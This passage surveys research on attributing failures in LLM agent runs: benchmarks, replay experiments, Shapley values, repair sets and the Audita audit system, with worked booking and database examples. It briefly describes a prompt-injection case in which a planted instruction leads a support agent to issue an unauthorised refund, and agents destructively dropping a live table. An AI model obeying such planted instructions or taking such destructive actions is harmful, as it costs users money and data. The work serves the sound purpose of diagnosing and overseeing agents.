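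The same labels sometimes mark later steps instead of the earliest one. If an agent repeats an unsuccessful search without changing it, Yeh and colleagues excuse the first search as exploration and mark all the repetitions. Their detection method learns what successful runs look like and flags steps that deviate from the pattern. They point out that such a step may not have caused the failure, and that the step that did may look normal.

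### Scores on the benchmark

The scores below are the percentages of Who&When logs for which a method named exactly the marked step.

| Method | Automatically built systems, 126 logs | Hand-designed system, 58 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Best of three prompting methods with GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues | 25.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 with a revised prompt and the correct answer, Ma and colleagues | 45.8 | 23.6 |
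| AgentRx, run by Qi and colleagues | 41.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 prompted directly, Qi and colleagues | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| TRAJDEBUG, Qi and colleagues | 48.4 | 22.4 |
| FALAT, best result with any of three models, Rafi and colleagues | 46.0 | 29.1 |

The highest scores in these papers are 48.4% on the short logs and 29.1% on the long ones. The differences between the top scores are very small; on 58 logs, FALAT and Claude Opus 4.6 are about one log apart. The methods also used different models, and some results are the best of several configurations.

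Part of the improvement since 2025 came from changes unrelated to causal reasoning. In the first tests the steps had no numbers, and about 14% of GPT-4o's answers on the long logs named a step beyond the end of the log. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those logs from 6% to 21%. Adding the annotators' instructions raised accuracy to 24%.

Xia and colleagues found a pattern in some of the remaining errors. Methods often blame agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. Their own method, AgentLocate, asks a language model to judge whether correcting a step would have reversed the failure, but doesn't run the corrected trajectory. They suggest modelling how errors spread, so that a method can distinguish the source of a failure from where it shows. This would help with inherited errors. In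 the purge example, however, the later error did not come from the earlier one, and a method that had learned to avoid blaming late steps would be more likely to blame step 3.

Better agreement among annotators would not settle the causal question either, because people can agree on which error came first without knowing whether correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Qi and colleagues built another benchmark of 486 failures in customer service and programming, with three annotators per log. Agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for programming, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

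### Where to begin a repair

The best argument for the earliest-error rule is that it gives a developer a place to start. The first serious error changes the situation for every later step, so later mistakes may vanish once the developer corrects it. If they don't, they will show up in the next run. A developer who fixes the month at step 4 and reruns the booking will see the task fail on the budget, and can then fix the hotel. For a preempted error like the purge, the rule also identifies a fault that would have caused the same loss on another day.

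Qi and colleagues tested whether such diagnoses help in practice by turning each one into advice for the agent, which then retried the failed task. The average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model simply asked to find the critical error raised it to 87.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on TRAJDEBUG's more careful tracing. They did not report how often the agent would have succeeded on a second try without advice.

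Starting with the earliest error can still mislead a developer who stops there. A minimal repair set avoids this if whoever computes it doesn't assume the agent will do everything else right.

The label is much weaker as a causal finding. Choosing the earliest candidate is a convention for breaking ties, and the candidates depend on an ideal continuation that the annotators never ran. An incident report that named step 3 as the cause of the missing data would contradict a log in which the purge removed no rows. But step 3 would be the right answer on a benchmark that followed the formula, and a method that correctly reported that step 9 deleted the table would score zero.

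## Replay experiments on failed language-model agents

Replay tests whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, which someone reading the log can only guess. An investigator restores the environment and the agent's context to their state just before the step, changes the step or has the agent choose again, and lets the agent continue. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so the investigator repeats this several times and compares the rate of failure with the recorded outcome.

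The agent therefore reruns the later steps, rather than replaying them as recorded or following an ideal continuation. It may repeat its later mistakes or happen to avoid them. When a trajectory contains two errors that are each enough to cause failure, the result of the experiment depends heavily on whether the agent repeats the later one.

### Redrawing a step from the same policy

Causal Agent Replay (Shah, 2026) can change a step in five ways: redraw the action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to a different model from that step onward. Its estimates of responsibility use only the first.

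In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the decision sometimes prevents the refund, because the agent sometimes ignores the planted instruction, but redrawing the confirmation cannot, because the refund has already been issued.

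For each step, the method keeps all earlier actions as recorded, redraws the step and runs the agent forward many times. It then calculates how far the probability of failure has shifted from the recorded run, with a confidence interval. The size of this shift does not reliably identify the cause, because redrawing an early step also redraws every later step. In Mahale's four-step chain, a step with no influence on the outcome has exactly the same average effect as the decisive retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so no threshold could separate the two steps.

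Shah's rule selects the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero, regardless of the effect's size. Choosing again at a later step no longer prevents the run from failing.

Which step gets blamed depends on how much the agent's choices still vary. Shah thinks it is a mistake to blame the call that issues the refund, since it follows mechanically from the decision before it. In Mahale's chain, however, the rule always selected the final tool call, because that call had a 10% chance of coming out differently. When Mahale removed this chance, the redrawn call was identical every time, so its measured effect was exactly zero. Mahale points out that such a zero means the experiment measured nothing, not that the step had no influence. Redrawing therefore can't test the influence of a harmful command that the agent would always choose again.

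Since the rule names a single step, it cannot represent a failure that two steps share. Shah therefore adds an estimate of the Shapley value, each step's average contribution over all orders of adding the steps. The quantity to divide is

v(S) = the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional step, so the method samples random orders, pairs each with its reverse, and stops when it reaches its limit on reruns.

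### Two errors and a 0.3 chance of repeating each

Shah checked the estimate on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Failure is certain when both steps keep their recorded actions, and has probability q² when the agent redraws both, where q is the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong. The exact total is therefore 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies q = 0.3, and by symmetry the exact share of each step is 0.455. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step, with a total of 0.909.

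This test does not cover redundant errors, such as the two booking errors, the wrong month at step 4 and the over-budget hotel at step 11. Suppose again that the agent errs with probability 0.3 whenever it redraws either step, independently of the other. Redrawing from step 4 lets the agent make both choices again. It succeeds only if it gets both right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it still fails with probability 0.51. Redrawing only step 11 leaves the June fare in place, so the task always fails.

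| | Failure requires both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure, redrawing from the earlier error | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Probability of failure, redrawing only the later error | 0.30 | 1 |
| Step that Shah's rule names | The later error | The earlier error |
| Shapley value of each error | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Total | 0.91 | 0.49 |

For the bookings, the rule selects step 4. Failure did become inevitable there, because nothing after step 4 could have recovered the fare. But the rule omits step 11, and a developer who made sure the month was correct would still see the booking fail in three runs out of ten.

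Step 4's effect also comes from redrawing step 11. Mahale's alternative estimator removes that influence by rerunning the later steps with the same noise as in the original run. If the choice of hotel depends only on its own noise, the agent books the same expensive hotel again, and redrawing step 4 changes nothing. Both errors then have an effect of zero, just as both fail the but-for test with a frozen continuation. Mahale had already shown that a zero from this estimator doesn't prove a step harmless, using runs in which a step's direct influence and its influence through a later step cancel out. Redundancy also produces a misleading zero, but without any cancellation.

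With nothing held, the probability of failure is 0.51. Holding either error raises it to 1, and holding the other as well adds nothing. Each error comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is half of 0.49, or 0.245. The earlier calculation for these bookings gave each error 1/2 because its baseline was a faultless run, whereas the baseline here is an agent that would fail about half the time anyway.

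The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* credits Causal Agent Replay with using Shapley values to detect redundancy and synergy. The values alone can't do this, because each step would also get 0.245 in a failure that requires both errors if the agent went wrong with probability 0.71 on each redraw. The two cases differ in the probability of failure when one error is held and the other redrawn, which is 1 if either error is enough and 0.71 if the failure requires both. The method has to estimate such probabilities to compute the Shapley values, so a developer looking for redundancy would do better to read them directly.

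More errors make the effect harder to find. With ten errors that are each enough to cause failure, an agent that redraws all ten steps succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. In more than half of experiments with 20 reruns, every rerun would fail. The experiment would then provide no evidence that any of the ten errors mattered.

### The purge and the drop get the same score

The same arithmetic applies to the customer table. Step 3 schedules a purge for 18:00, step 9 drops the table at 15:00, and an evaluator checks at 20:00 whether the data are missing. Suppose again that each redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3. If the agent redraws only step 9, the purge deletes the table even when the new step does not drop it.

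| Outcome recorded | Failure, redrawing from step 3 | Failure, redrawing only step 9 | Step the rule names | Shapley value, step 3 | Shapley value, step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data missing at 20:00 | 0.51 | 1 | Step 3 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Data missing at 15:00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Step 9 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the 20:00 outcome, the rule selects the step that deleted nothing, and the two steps have equal Shapley values. If the purge were moved to noon, step 3 would delete the data and the drop would remove nothing, but every number in the first row would stay the same. Replay that records only the final outcome cannot show which process finished first, for the same reason that a causal model without the mediators cannot. More reruns would only give more precise estimates of the same numbers.

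Checking at 15:00 gives the expected answer. Shah's method allows this check because the user supplies the function that scores the outcome, and that function can use the whole trajectory. As before, though, the earlier deadline changes the question. For the loss at 20:00, the evidence is again the number of rows each command removed. If the database recorded that number, no replay is needed to find it.

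### What the restored state leaves out

Replay can also identify step 9 for a bad reason. Suppose the investigator's snapshot contains the database but not the queue of scheduled jobs. The purge then never runs in the replay, so the table survives whenever the redrawn step 9 leaves it intact, and the rule identifies step 9. This answer is correct only because the snapshot omits the purge that would have destroyed the table anyway. In a case where the scheduled job was harmless, nobody would notice the omission.

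Two studies from 2026 measured how well restored states match the originals, and neither used a language model to choose the actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed all the divergence. The final grade never differed, so checking only final outcomes would have missed the divergence.

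Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Printed output, database changes and test results all matched in 42 cases. Database changes alone matched in 66 cases and test results alone in 70, so most of the mismatches were only in printed output. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised the number of full matches from 42 to 68. In one case that passed every check with and without the reset, the same subsequent request to an app wrote different rows to the database because the generator was in a different position, so two states that pass these checks can still diverge at the agent's next action.

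Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported figures for how often the states restored by agent replay methods agree with live ones. Shah's method calls for measuring this, but his paper gives no figure and demonstrates the method on simulated tools without real side effects. For late preemption, restoring the pending jobs and the clock matters as much as restoring the random numbers, because the jobs and the clock determine what the preempted process would have done.

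### Successes that would have happened anyway

The experiments described so far redraw a step from the agent's own policy. Other methods replace the step with a correction and test whether the task then succeeds. CausalFlow counts a step as responsible if any of three corrections leads to success. Using this method, Bonagiri and colleagues found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

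In the booking example, correcting the month at step 4 succeeds whenever the agent then picks an affordable hotel, so at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Correcting the hotel at step 11 never succeeds. CausalFlow would therefore almost always label step 4 as responsible and never step 11. The 744 runs it could not repair may include some with two persistent errors, but they also include runs where the agent lacked information or the model proposed poor corrections. The paper does not count these cases separately.

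Replay can count an earlier, harmless step as responsible for the failure. In one version of the example, the agent searched from the wrong airport at step 2 and corrected this at step 3. Correcting step 2 in a rerun makes no difference to the trip, but the agent gets another chance to choose both the month and the hotel correctly, so the rerun succeeds with probability 0.49. With three attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds and the harmless step is counted as responsible.

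This calculation assumes an imaginary agent, and real agents may recover by chance less often. Bonagiri and colleagues found only one or two responsible steps in most of the runs they repaired, which suggests that chance recoveries were not common. For three of their four sets of tasks, however, a language model predicted the result of the rerun, and its predictions could easily fail to account for chance.

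Chance matters more when a method stops at its first success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used replay to produce labels for training a model that finds errors. A language model that has the correct answer proposes a correction for step after step, starting from the beginning, and the system reruns the rest each time. The label goes to the earliest correction that succeeds. Applied to the booking agent, with three harmless steps before step 4 and one rerun per step, the procedure would produce these labels:

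- one of the three harmless steps, with probability 0.87;
- step 4, with probability 0.09;
- no label, with probability 0.04.

If the agent reliably repeats its choice of hotel, no correction succeeds and the trajectory drops out of this part of the data. Xia and colleagues likewise define a decisive step only for failures that a single correction would reverse. AgenTracer's remaining labels come from successful runs into which the system inserts one fault. That fault is decisive by construction, so these examples contain no second error that would have caused the failure alone. Few failures in either set have redundant causes, so a model trained on both may have learned to attribute every failure to a single step.

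*REFLECT* uses replay to revise a diagnosis. It patches a suspected step, reruns the agent and treats a change from failure to success as evidence that the suspicion was correct. It has the same weakness as DoVer when two errors are each sufficient to cause failure, because the task may still fail after a perfect patch to step 4.

### Comparing a repair with the original action

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, asked how many apparent repairs are only new attempts that happened to succeed. They collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task without guidance succeeded within three attempts for 6.90% of the failures, and a single rerun reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time. Most of the other reruns failed differently. Successes were no more stable, since 85 of 162 reruns of originally successful tasks failed.

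A rerun can succeed without fixing the original mistake. In one task, the question was how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The system never found the weather records, in the failed run or in the reruns. In one rerun, it still gave the accepted answer of 30%, but stated that it had relied on general patterns.

Luan and colleagues restart the system and feed it the recorded results until it reaches the step to be changed, which avoids resampling the early steps. With one intervention per failed run, changing a random step repaired 3.73% of the runs, and changing a step that showed signs of trouble repaired 20.15%. The second method also gave the agent advice tailored to the problem, so choosing a better step may explain only part of the difference.

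A more direct control is to rerun the agent from the same step with its original action. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this into their benchmark, in which a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They restore the state before that step and run the agent five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates. For the bookings, the expected values are:

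| Step changed | Success with a correction | Success with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, harmless search | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4, wrong month | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 11, over-budget hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The control removes the credit for the harmless search but keeps the credit for the month. It can't help with the hotel, because the trip still fails after any correction at step 11.

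Correcting for luck made a large difference. When Canale and Soulis reran agents from random steps with their original actions, 27.7% of the runs succeeded. Subtracting the success rate of a second set of such runs gave a score of −0.6 points, close to the expected zero. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, which they had selected because the agents failed consistently.

No model repaired five of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't undo. But the five unrepaired failures don't show how often this happens. One action can repair a failure with two errors, each enough to cause it, if the agent then avoids the second error. A failure with only one error can also go unrepaired by every model because the error is hard to diagnose.

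Requiring a repair to succeed twice also reduces the influence of luck. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the software around an agent, counts a repair only if a second replay also completes the task. For the booking agent, this would cut the harmless search's chance of passing from 0.49 to 0.24. But it would also cut the chance for a correct repair of step 4 from 0.70 to 0.49, so this test is cruder than comparing with the original action.

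Neither control identifies the step that deleted the customer table. Correcting the purge at step 3 has a causal repair of 0.70, by the same calculation as for the month. At step 9, sparing the table doesn't help while the purge is pending, but a model could propose cancelling the purge instead of dropping the table. That one action removes both threats, and it earns credit if the agent doesn't drop the table later. Canale and Soulis accept both early and late repairs. For example, an agent that skipped a policy at step 5 and issued the wrong refund at step 40 can succeed after a correction at either step. They state that their score measures whether an intervention works, not where the failure began.

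### Repairs that need two changes

If no single correction is enough, the natural next experiment is to correct two steps at once. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for all minimal repair sets up to a chosen size. They use replay to check that correcting the whole set fixes the failure and that correcting any smaller part of it does not.

When either of two errors is enough to make the task fail, both have to be repaired, so the only minimal repair set for the bookings is {4, 11}. If the task failed only when both the month and the hotel were wrong, repairing either one would be enough, and there would be two minimal sets, {4} and {11}. Li and colleagues call {4, 11} a joint repair, and {4} and {11} alternative repairs.

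The method uses a graph of which events influence which to discard events with no path to the failure. It replays each remaining event with a correct message in its place, then tests pairs, skipping any pair that includes an event whose correction alone prevented the failure. The correct messages come from a matching run without errors, so the method locates faults without finding repairs for them.

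Li and colleagues tested it on 90 simulated four-agent workflows, 30 each for single errors, joint repairs and alternative repairs. Each score is the share of workflows for which a method returned exactly the right collection of sets.

| Method | Joint repairs | All three types | Replays per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 25.3 |
| Every single event and every pair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 56.3 |
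| Single events only | 0.000 | 0.667 | 10.7 |
| Two events with the highest Shapley values | 1.000 | 0.333 | 3,285.3 |

The zero for single events follows from the definition of a joint repair, which is one that no single change achieves. Still, it shows a limitation of CausalFlow and similar methods, which test only single steps and therefore miss joint repairs. The Shapley ranking has the opposite problem because it always returns two events, which is correct only for joint repairs.

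A smaller test with a real language model gave the same results. A planner passed an arithmetic problem to two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their answers. Li and colleagues corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent. Their method found the right sets in all 24 cases with an average of 10 model calls, compared with 21 for testing every event and every pair. Testing events one at a time again found none of the joint repairs, and a language model that only read the log also found none.

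These successes depend on a restriction that excludes failures of a single agent. The method applies to a pair of events only if they come from different agents, neither influences the other, and their effects meet at some later event. The two solvers meet all three conditions. Steps 4 and 11 of the booking meet at most the third, because one agent took both steps and the first purchase was in its context when it made the second. The simulated tests also included 30 workflows in which one error came upstream of the other, which is the pattern that occurs within a single trajectory. The method returned no answer for any of them, as Li and colleagues intended.

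The method also needs an accurate graph. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of its connections, the method's score on the 90 workflows fell from 1.000 to 0.552.

An investigator could drop the restriction and test every pair of steps. A trajectory of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs. Adding the single steps and the unchanged run gives 1,276 combinations, each needing several reruns. That is acceptable for an important failure in a simulation that takes little compute. The greater difficulty is that a correction prepared for step 11 can be applied only if step 11 still happens. Once the agent has a May fare, it might compare different hotels, book in another order or ask the user a question. The investigator then can't apply the second correction without freezing the steps in between, which the agent might never have taken after buying the right fare.

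*SIRCA* avoids the problem by not replaying anything. It uses a language model to propose up to four repairs and to judge whether they would be sufficient and how little they alter. Each repair may change several steps, so it could return the month and the hotel together. It also excludes any step whose result a later step overwrote or repaired, which would remove the first write to the blocklist when the second replaces it. But because nothing is rerun, the judgement that a repair is sufficient is only a prediction.

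Errors in a single agent's trajectory are easier to repair one after another. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that one intervention is often insufficient because a trajectory can contain several errors and the repair can introduce new ones. Its method returns to a chosen step, makes a change, continues the run from there and treats the result as a new trajectory that it can also repair. In the booking example, it could correct the month and, if the agent then chose an expensive hotel, correct that choice in the new run. The method doesn't have to assume that the old step 11 still exists.

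The search ends with a working run and a list of changes, which may be longer than necessary and may refer to steps that were never in the original log. For the customer table, the list could contain both the purge and the drop, since the data survive only if the agent does neither. A developer would know what to change, but the list would not show which command had deleted the table.

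## An audit system that discards actions whose effect never arrived

Checking a log for which commands had any effect can show whether the purge or the drop deleted the customer table, which a replay of the final outcome can't. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds an audit system around that check for groups of AI agents that command robots, where a vendor, an operator and an insurer may each blame the others for an accident. The system tests for production first and then for dependence.

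Each command in an Audita log records its author, the earlier messages it acts on and the change it should bring about. Du and Chen call the links to earlier messages "citations" and the intended change the "committed effect". The user defines the outcome as a condition on the recorded state, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The analysis then has three stages.

1. The production gate keeps a command only if its committed effect occurred and a chain of citations, with every effect along it confirmed, leads from the command to the outcome.
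2. The grading stage applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands. A cause gets the grade 1/(x + w), where x is the number of commands in it and w the number of variables in its witness. An agent's score is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its commands.
3. The replay stage removes the cause, reruns the rest and reports the cause only if the probability of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

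The grade is a version of the degree of responsibility. Treating each step of one trajectory as if it had its own author gives scores for steps instead of agents.

Du and Chen prove that if adding a command can never prevent the outcome, the witness in the second stage is always empty. The causes are then the smallest sets of commands whose removal prevents the outcome, and the grade is one divided by the size of the set. All their scenarios have this property once the gate has been applied. The modified definition deals with preemption by holding facts fixed, but no facts are held fixed in these scenarios, so the gate alone has to deal with it.

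### A halted command and two sufficient ones

In Audita's preemption scenario, an agent issues a hazardous command, but a supervisor's halt arrives first, so the dispatcher, which passes commands to the robots, discards the command. A later command then causes an accident. Audita's gate drops the first command because it had no effect, and the later command gets a grade of 1. Audita also checks each agent's conduct against a list of duties, so it still reports that the first agent broke a rule.

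This differs from the purge because the halt stopped the first command, and the later command played no part in stopping it. The accident would not have happened without the later command, so the but-for test already gives the right answer.

In the redundancy scenario, two planners each issue a command that is enough to cause the accident. The dispatcher issues a command citing both, and a robot carries it out. Both planners' commands pass the gate. As with the two booking errors, only the pair is a cause, so each planner gets 1/2. The dispatcher and the robot get 1 each, because each is necessary for the accident. By these grades alone, the dispatcher would rank above the two planners who made the mistake. Audita therefore marks agents that only passed on what they received, and classifies an agent as culpable only if it both broke a duty and helped to cause the harm.

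If the dispatcher had cited only the first planner, the second planner's command would have had no path to the accident, so the grades would be 1 and 0 instead of 1/2 each. Du and Chen call this case the inert twin. In their simulated factory, the messages in the two cases are identical, and the only difference is a lock that keeps the second command from moving its machine.

### What the log must show about the purge

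For the gate to drop step 3, which scheduled the purge, the log needs three things:

- a citation that links the job at 18:00 to step 3;
- a committed effect for step 3, namely that the job removes the customer data at 18:00;
- the number of customer rows the job actually removed, which was zero.

The result depends on how the committed effect is worded. If the effect is only that a job enters the scheduler, it occurred in the morning as planned, and step 3 could pass the gate through step 9, provided the log also treats every earlier step in the agent's context as something step 9 acted on. If the effect is that the table is absent after 18:00, the state of the database matches it, even though the drop removed the table. Du and Chen avoid the second problem by comparing committed effects with recorded changes, not with the state afterward.

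In step 9, the agent mistook the live table for an old copy and dropped it. If the agent writes its own committed effect, it will say that an old copy disappears. No old copy did, so the gate would discard the command that deleted the data. The committed effect has to come from the command, which names the table, and not from the agent's account of what it intended. Many agent errors consist of this kind of mismatch between the intended change and the actual one.

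With suitable entries, the gate drops step 3, leaving step 9 as the only candidate. The second stage then gives step 9 a grade of 1. The replay stage can still reject it, depending on what happens to the purge.

| Treatment of the purge in the replay | Data at 20:00 without the drop | Finding for step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as scheduled | Missing | Fails the check, so Audita reports no cause |
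| It runs, but its removal stays at zero rows | Present | A cause with grade 1/2 |
| The replay leaves out step 3, which the gate discarded | Present | A cause with grade 1 |

The first row follows the plain description of the replay, and it reverses what the gate did. The second row uses the witness from the modified definition, and the grade falls to 1/2 because the formula counts the witness. The third row gives the answer most people want, but Du and Chen intend a successful replay to show that removing the cause would have prevented the harm. Here it would not have, because the purge was waiting. None of Audita's named scenarios has a backup that only the harmful command holds off, so they don't require a choice among the three rows.

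The two booking errors are easier to handle. Both bookings took effect and are visible in the final trip, so both pass the gate and each gets 1/2. But Audita tests a command by treating it as absent, and removing both bookings would leave the user with no flight and no hotel, which is also a failure. An investigator would have to substitute correct bookings, much as Audita inserts the halt that the rules required when a supervisor fails to issue it.

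In the simulated factory, removing a command also removes later commands that depended on it, but no agent issues a new one. This is close to a frozen continuation, so an agent that would have repeated a harmful command gets the same score as one that would not.

### Arithmetic teams and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model teams solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers according to a stated rule, and a verifier. They used three sets of 480 cases with deliberately inserted faults, and ran the main experiments with the model Qwen2.5-72B.

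For the second test, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory, with known correct responsibility scores. Each method analysed 300 incidents of each kind. The table gives each method's error, the distance between its scores and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Mathematics teams | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
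| Language-model judge that reads the whole log and names one culprit | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better on the teams, with an error of 0.159, less than a third of the judge's.

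More than half of that improvement came from the duties rather than the causal analysis. Without the duties, Audita's error on the mathematics teams was 0.408, the same as for changing one step at a time. The correct scores also assign responsibility only to agents that broke a duty, which favours a method built on the same principle. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041, against 0.111 for Audita.

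In 138 of these 145 failures, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to carry out a duty that would have caught it. Correcting either would have prevented the wrong answer, so both pass the but-for test. A judge that must name a single culprit leaves one of them out.

The factory results are better evidence about redundancy. When two commands are each enough to cause the outcome, changing one step at a time finds no cause, and a single-culprit judge can name only one of them. The preemption column is much less informative because changing one step at a time also has zero error there, as one would expect when the but-for test already works.

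Audita's perfect scores on CulpaBench show only that the program follows its definition, not that the definition is right. A separate program calculated the correct scores by rerunning the factory without various sets of commands. That procedure would give the purge and the drop 1/2 each, because the data survive only if the agent takes neither step, but the gate gives step 3 a score of 0. A version of CulpaBench with true late preemption would therefore need a different way to calculate the correct scores.

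Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of the accidents was overdetermined, because whenever several things went wrong, the harm required all of them. The redundancy scenario comes from legal and philosophical writing instead. The 42 records are a small sample of industrial accidents, and an agent that makes several mistakes in one long task may produce redundant errors more often.

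Another 300 factory incidents had no responsible agent. Audita named no agent in any of them, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the system. On the 184 logs of Who&When, a reduced version that only read the log identified the marked step 32.1% of the time, while three kinds of judge using the same model scored between 25.5% and 33.7%.

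The search for causes also takes roughly twice as long with each additional command, rising from about one second for eight commands to about a minute for fourteen. An investigator with a fifty-step trajectory would depend on the gate to discard most of the steps.

### Harm through a delay

Two separately written programs calculated the scores, and when Du and Chen compared the results, they found a flaw in an early version of the gate. That version discarded every halt command because of its type. A halt stops a machine, but it can still cause an accident by changing when the machine moves again. In one of their scenarios, a supervisor stops a vehicle because of a hazard and later lets it continue within the speed limit. The delay brings the vehicle into a person's path just as the person walks back.

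The early gate assigned too little responsibility to such halts. The final version checks for a path from the halt to the accident instead of using the command's type.

It would be easy to make the same mistake with an agent's log by discarding every search as harmless because it only reads data. A slow search can delay a payment until after a deadline, and its committed effect, a list of results, doesn't record the delay. A gate that followed only the search results would miss the search's effect on the payment. But one that counted every delay would let most steps through, which is the problem Lewis's theory of influence had.

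### Obstacles the car never saw

A self-driving car that crashes on a crowded track raises a similar problem, because it might have hit something else a little later. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study computer-controlled machines, using a simulated car driven by a neural network. They rerun a crash with some obstacles removed and look for the smallest set that still produces the crash.

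Two restrictions deal with backups. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash. The rerun must also end in the same type of failure, which the user defines, for example as a collision with the same obstacle. In one example, the car crashes before detecting the third and fourth obstacles. Without the second, the car still crashes, but elsewhere. If every crash counted as the same type of failure, the remaining obstacles would wrongly seem to explain the original collision.

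This approach handles the purge well if the two commands replace the obstacles and the user defines a loss at 15:00 and a loss at 18:00 as separate failure types. The drop alone reproduces the loss at 15:00 and the purge alone does not, so the drop at step 9 is the explanation. But the model has no mediators between the inputs and the outcome, so the failure type has to specify when the loss occurred. If the only type is "missing at 20:00", either command is enough by itself, and the exhaustive search returns whichever it tests first.

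Elimelech and colleagues look for sets that are sufficient for a failure, not for sets whose removal would prevent it. For the two bookings, their method would return one of the errors, and correcting only that error would not prevent the failure. In later work, they plan to add the other kind of explanation, which corresponds to a minimal repair set.

They tested the method on 32 crashes with between 6 and 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed a median of 1,152 simulations and found explanations with a median of three obstacles. Another search, which first used 200 simulations to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, needed 399 in total and found explanations of the same size. With six obstacles, it needed 237 simulations, while the exhaustive search needed 64. In these tests, they measured the size of the explanations and the number of simulations needed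 to find them, but did not compare the explanations with independently known causes.

The method needs a simulator that can remove each obstacle, a record of what the car detected, and the user's list of failure types. For an agent's log, the list is the hardest part to write in advance, because the user has to distinguish the types of failure before anyone knows which matter.

### Averaging over what to hold fixed

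*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* keeps the witnesses of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition but averages over many of them instead of searching for one that works. In each trial, its method, probabilistic causal impact, picks some candidate causes to change and some other variables to hold at their actual values. The simplest version scores a candidate by how often the outcome changes in the trials that change that candidate. The full version also checks whether restoring the candidate's actual value reproduces the outcome.

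The purge example shows the effect of averaging. As before, L records whether the data are gone at 15:00, and P records whether the purge removes them. Suppose each trial is equally likely to change one step or two, and equally likely to hold none, one or both of L and P fixed.

| Steps changed | Neither held | Only L held | Only P held | Both held | Share of trials in which the data survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
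| Step 9 | Missing | Missing | Survive | Missing | 1/6 |
| Step 3 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | 0 |
| Both | Survive | Missing | Survive | Missing | 1/2 |

Trials that change both steps are twice as common as those that change only step 9, or only step 3. The scores are therefore

step 9: (1/6 + 2 × 1/2) / 3 = 7/18

step 3: (0 + 2 × 1/2) / 3 = 1/3

Step 9 ranks first, but only by 1/18, and step 3 still gets a substantial score although its purge deleted nothing. That score comes entirely from trials that also change step 9. The framework's proofs show that this can be fixed by discarding sets that contain a smaller cause, which restores the exact verdicts of the modified definition. Step 9 is a cause by itself, so the pair of steps 3 and 9 is discarded and step 3 scores 0.

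The same thing happens in the paper's version of an old puzzle, in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, another shoots a hole in his canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. When the poison is not always fatal, the shooter scores 1/2 and the poisoner still scores 1/8. The paper describes the 1/8 as a by-product of averaging, not as responsibility for the death.

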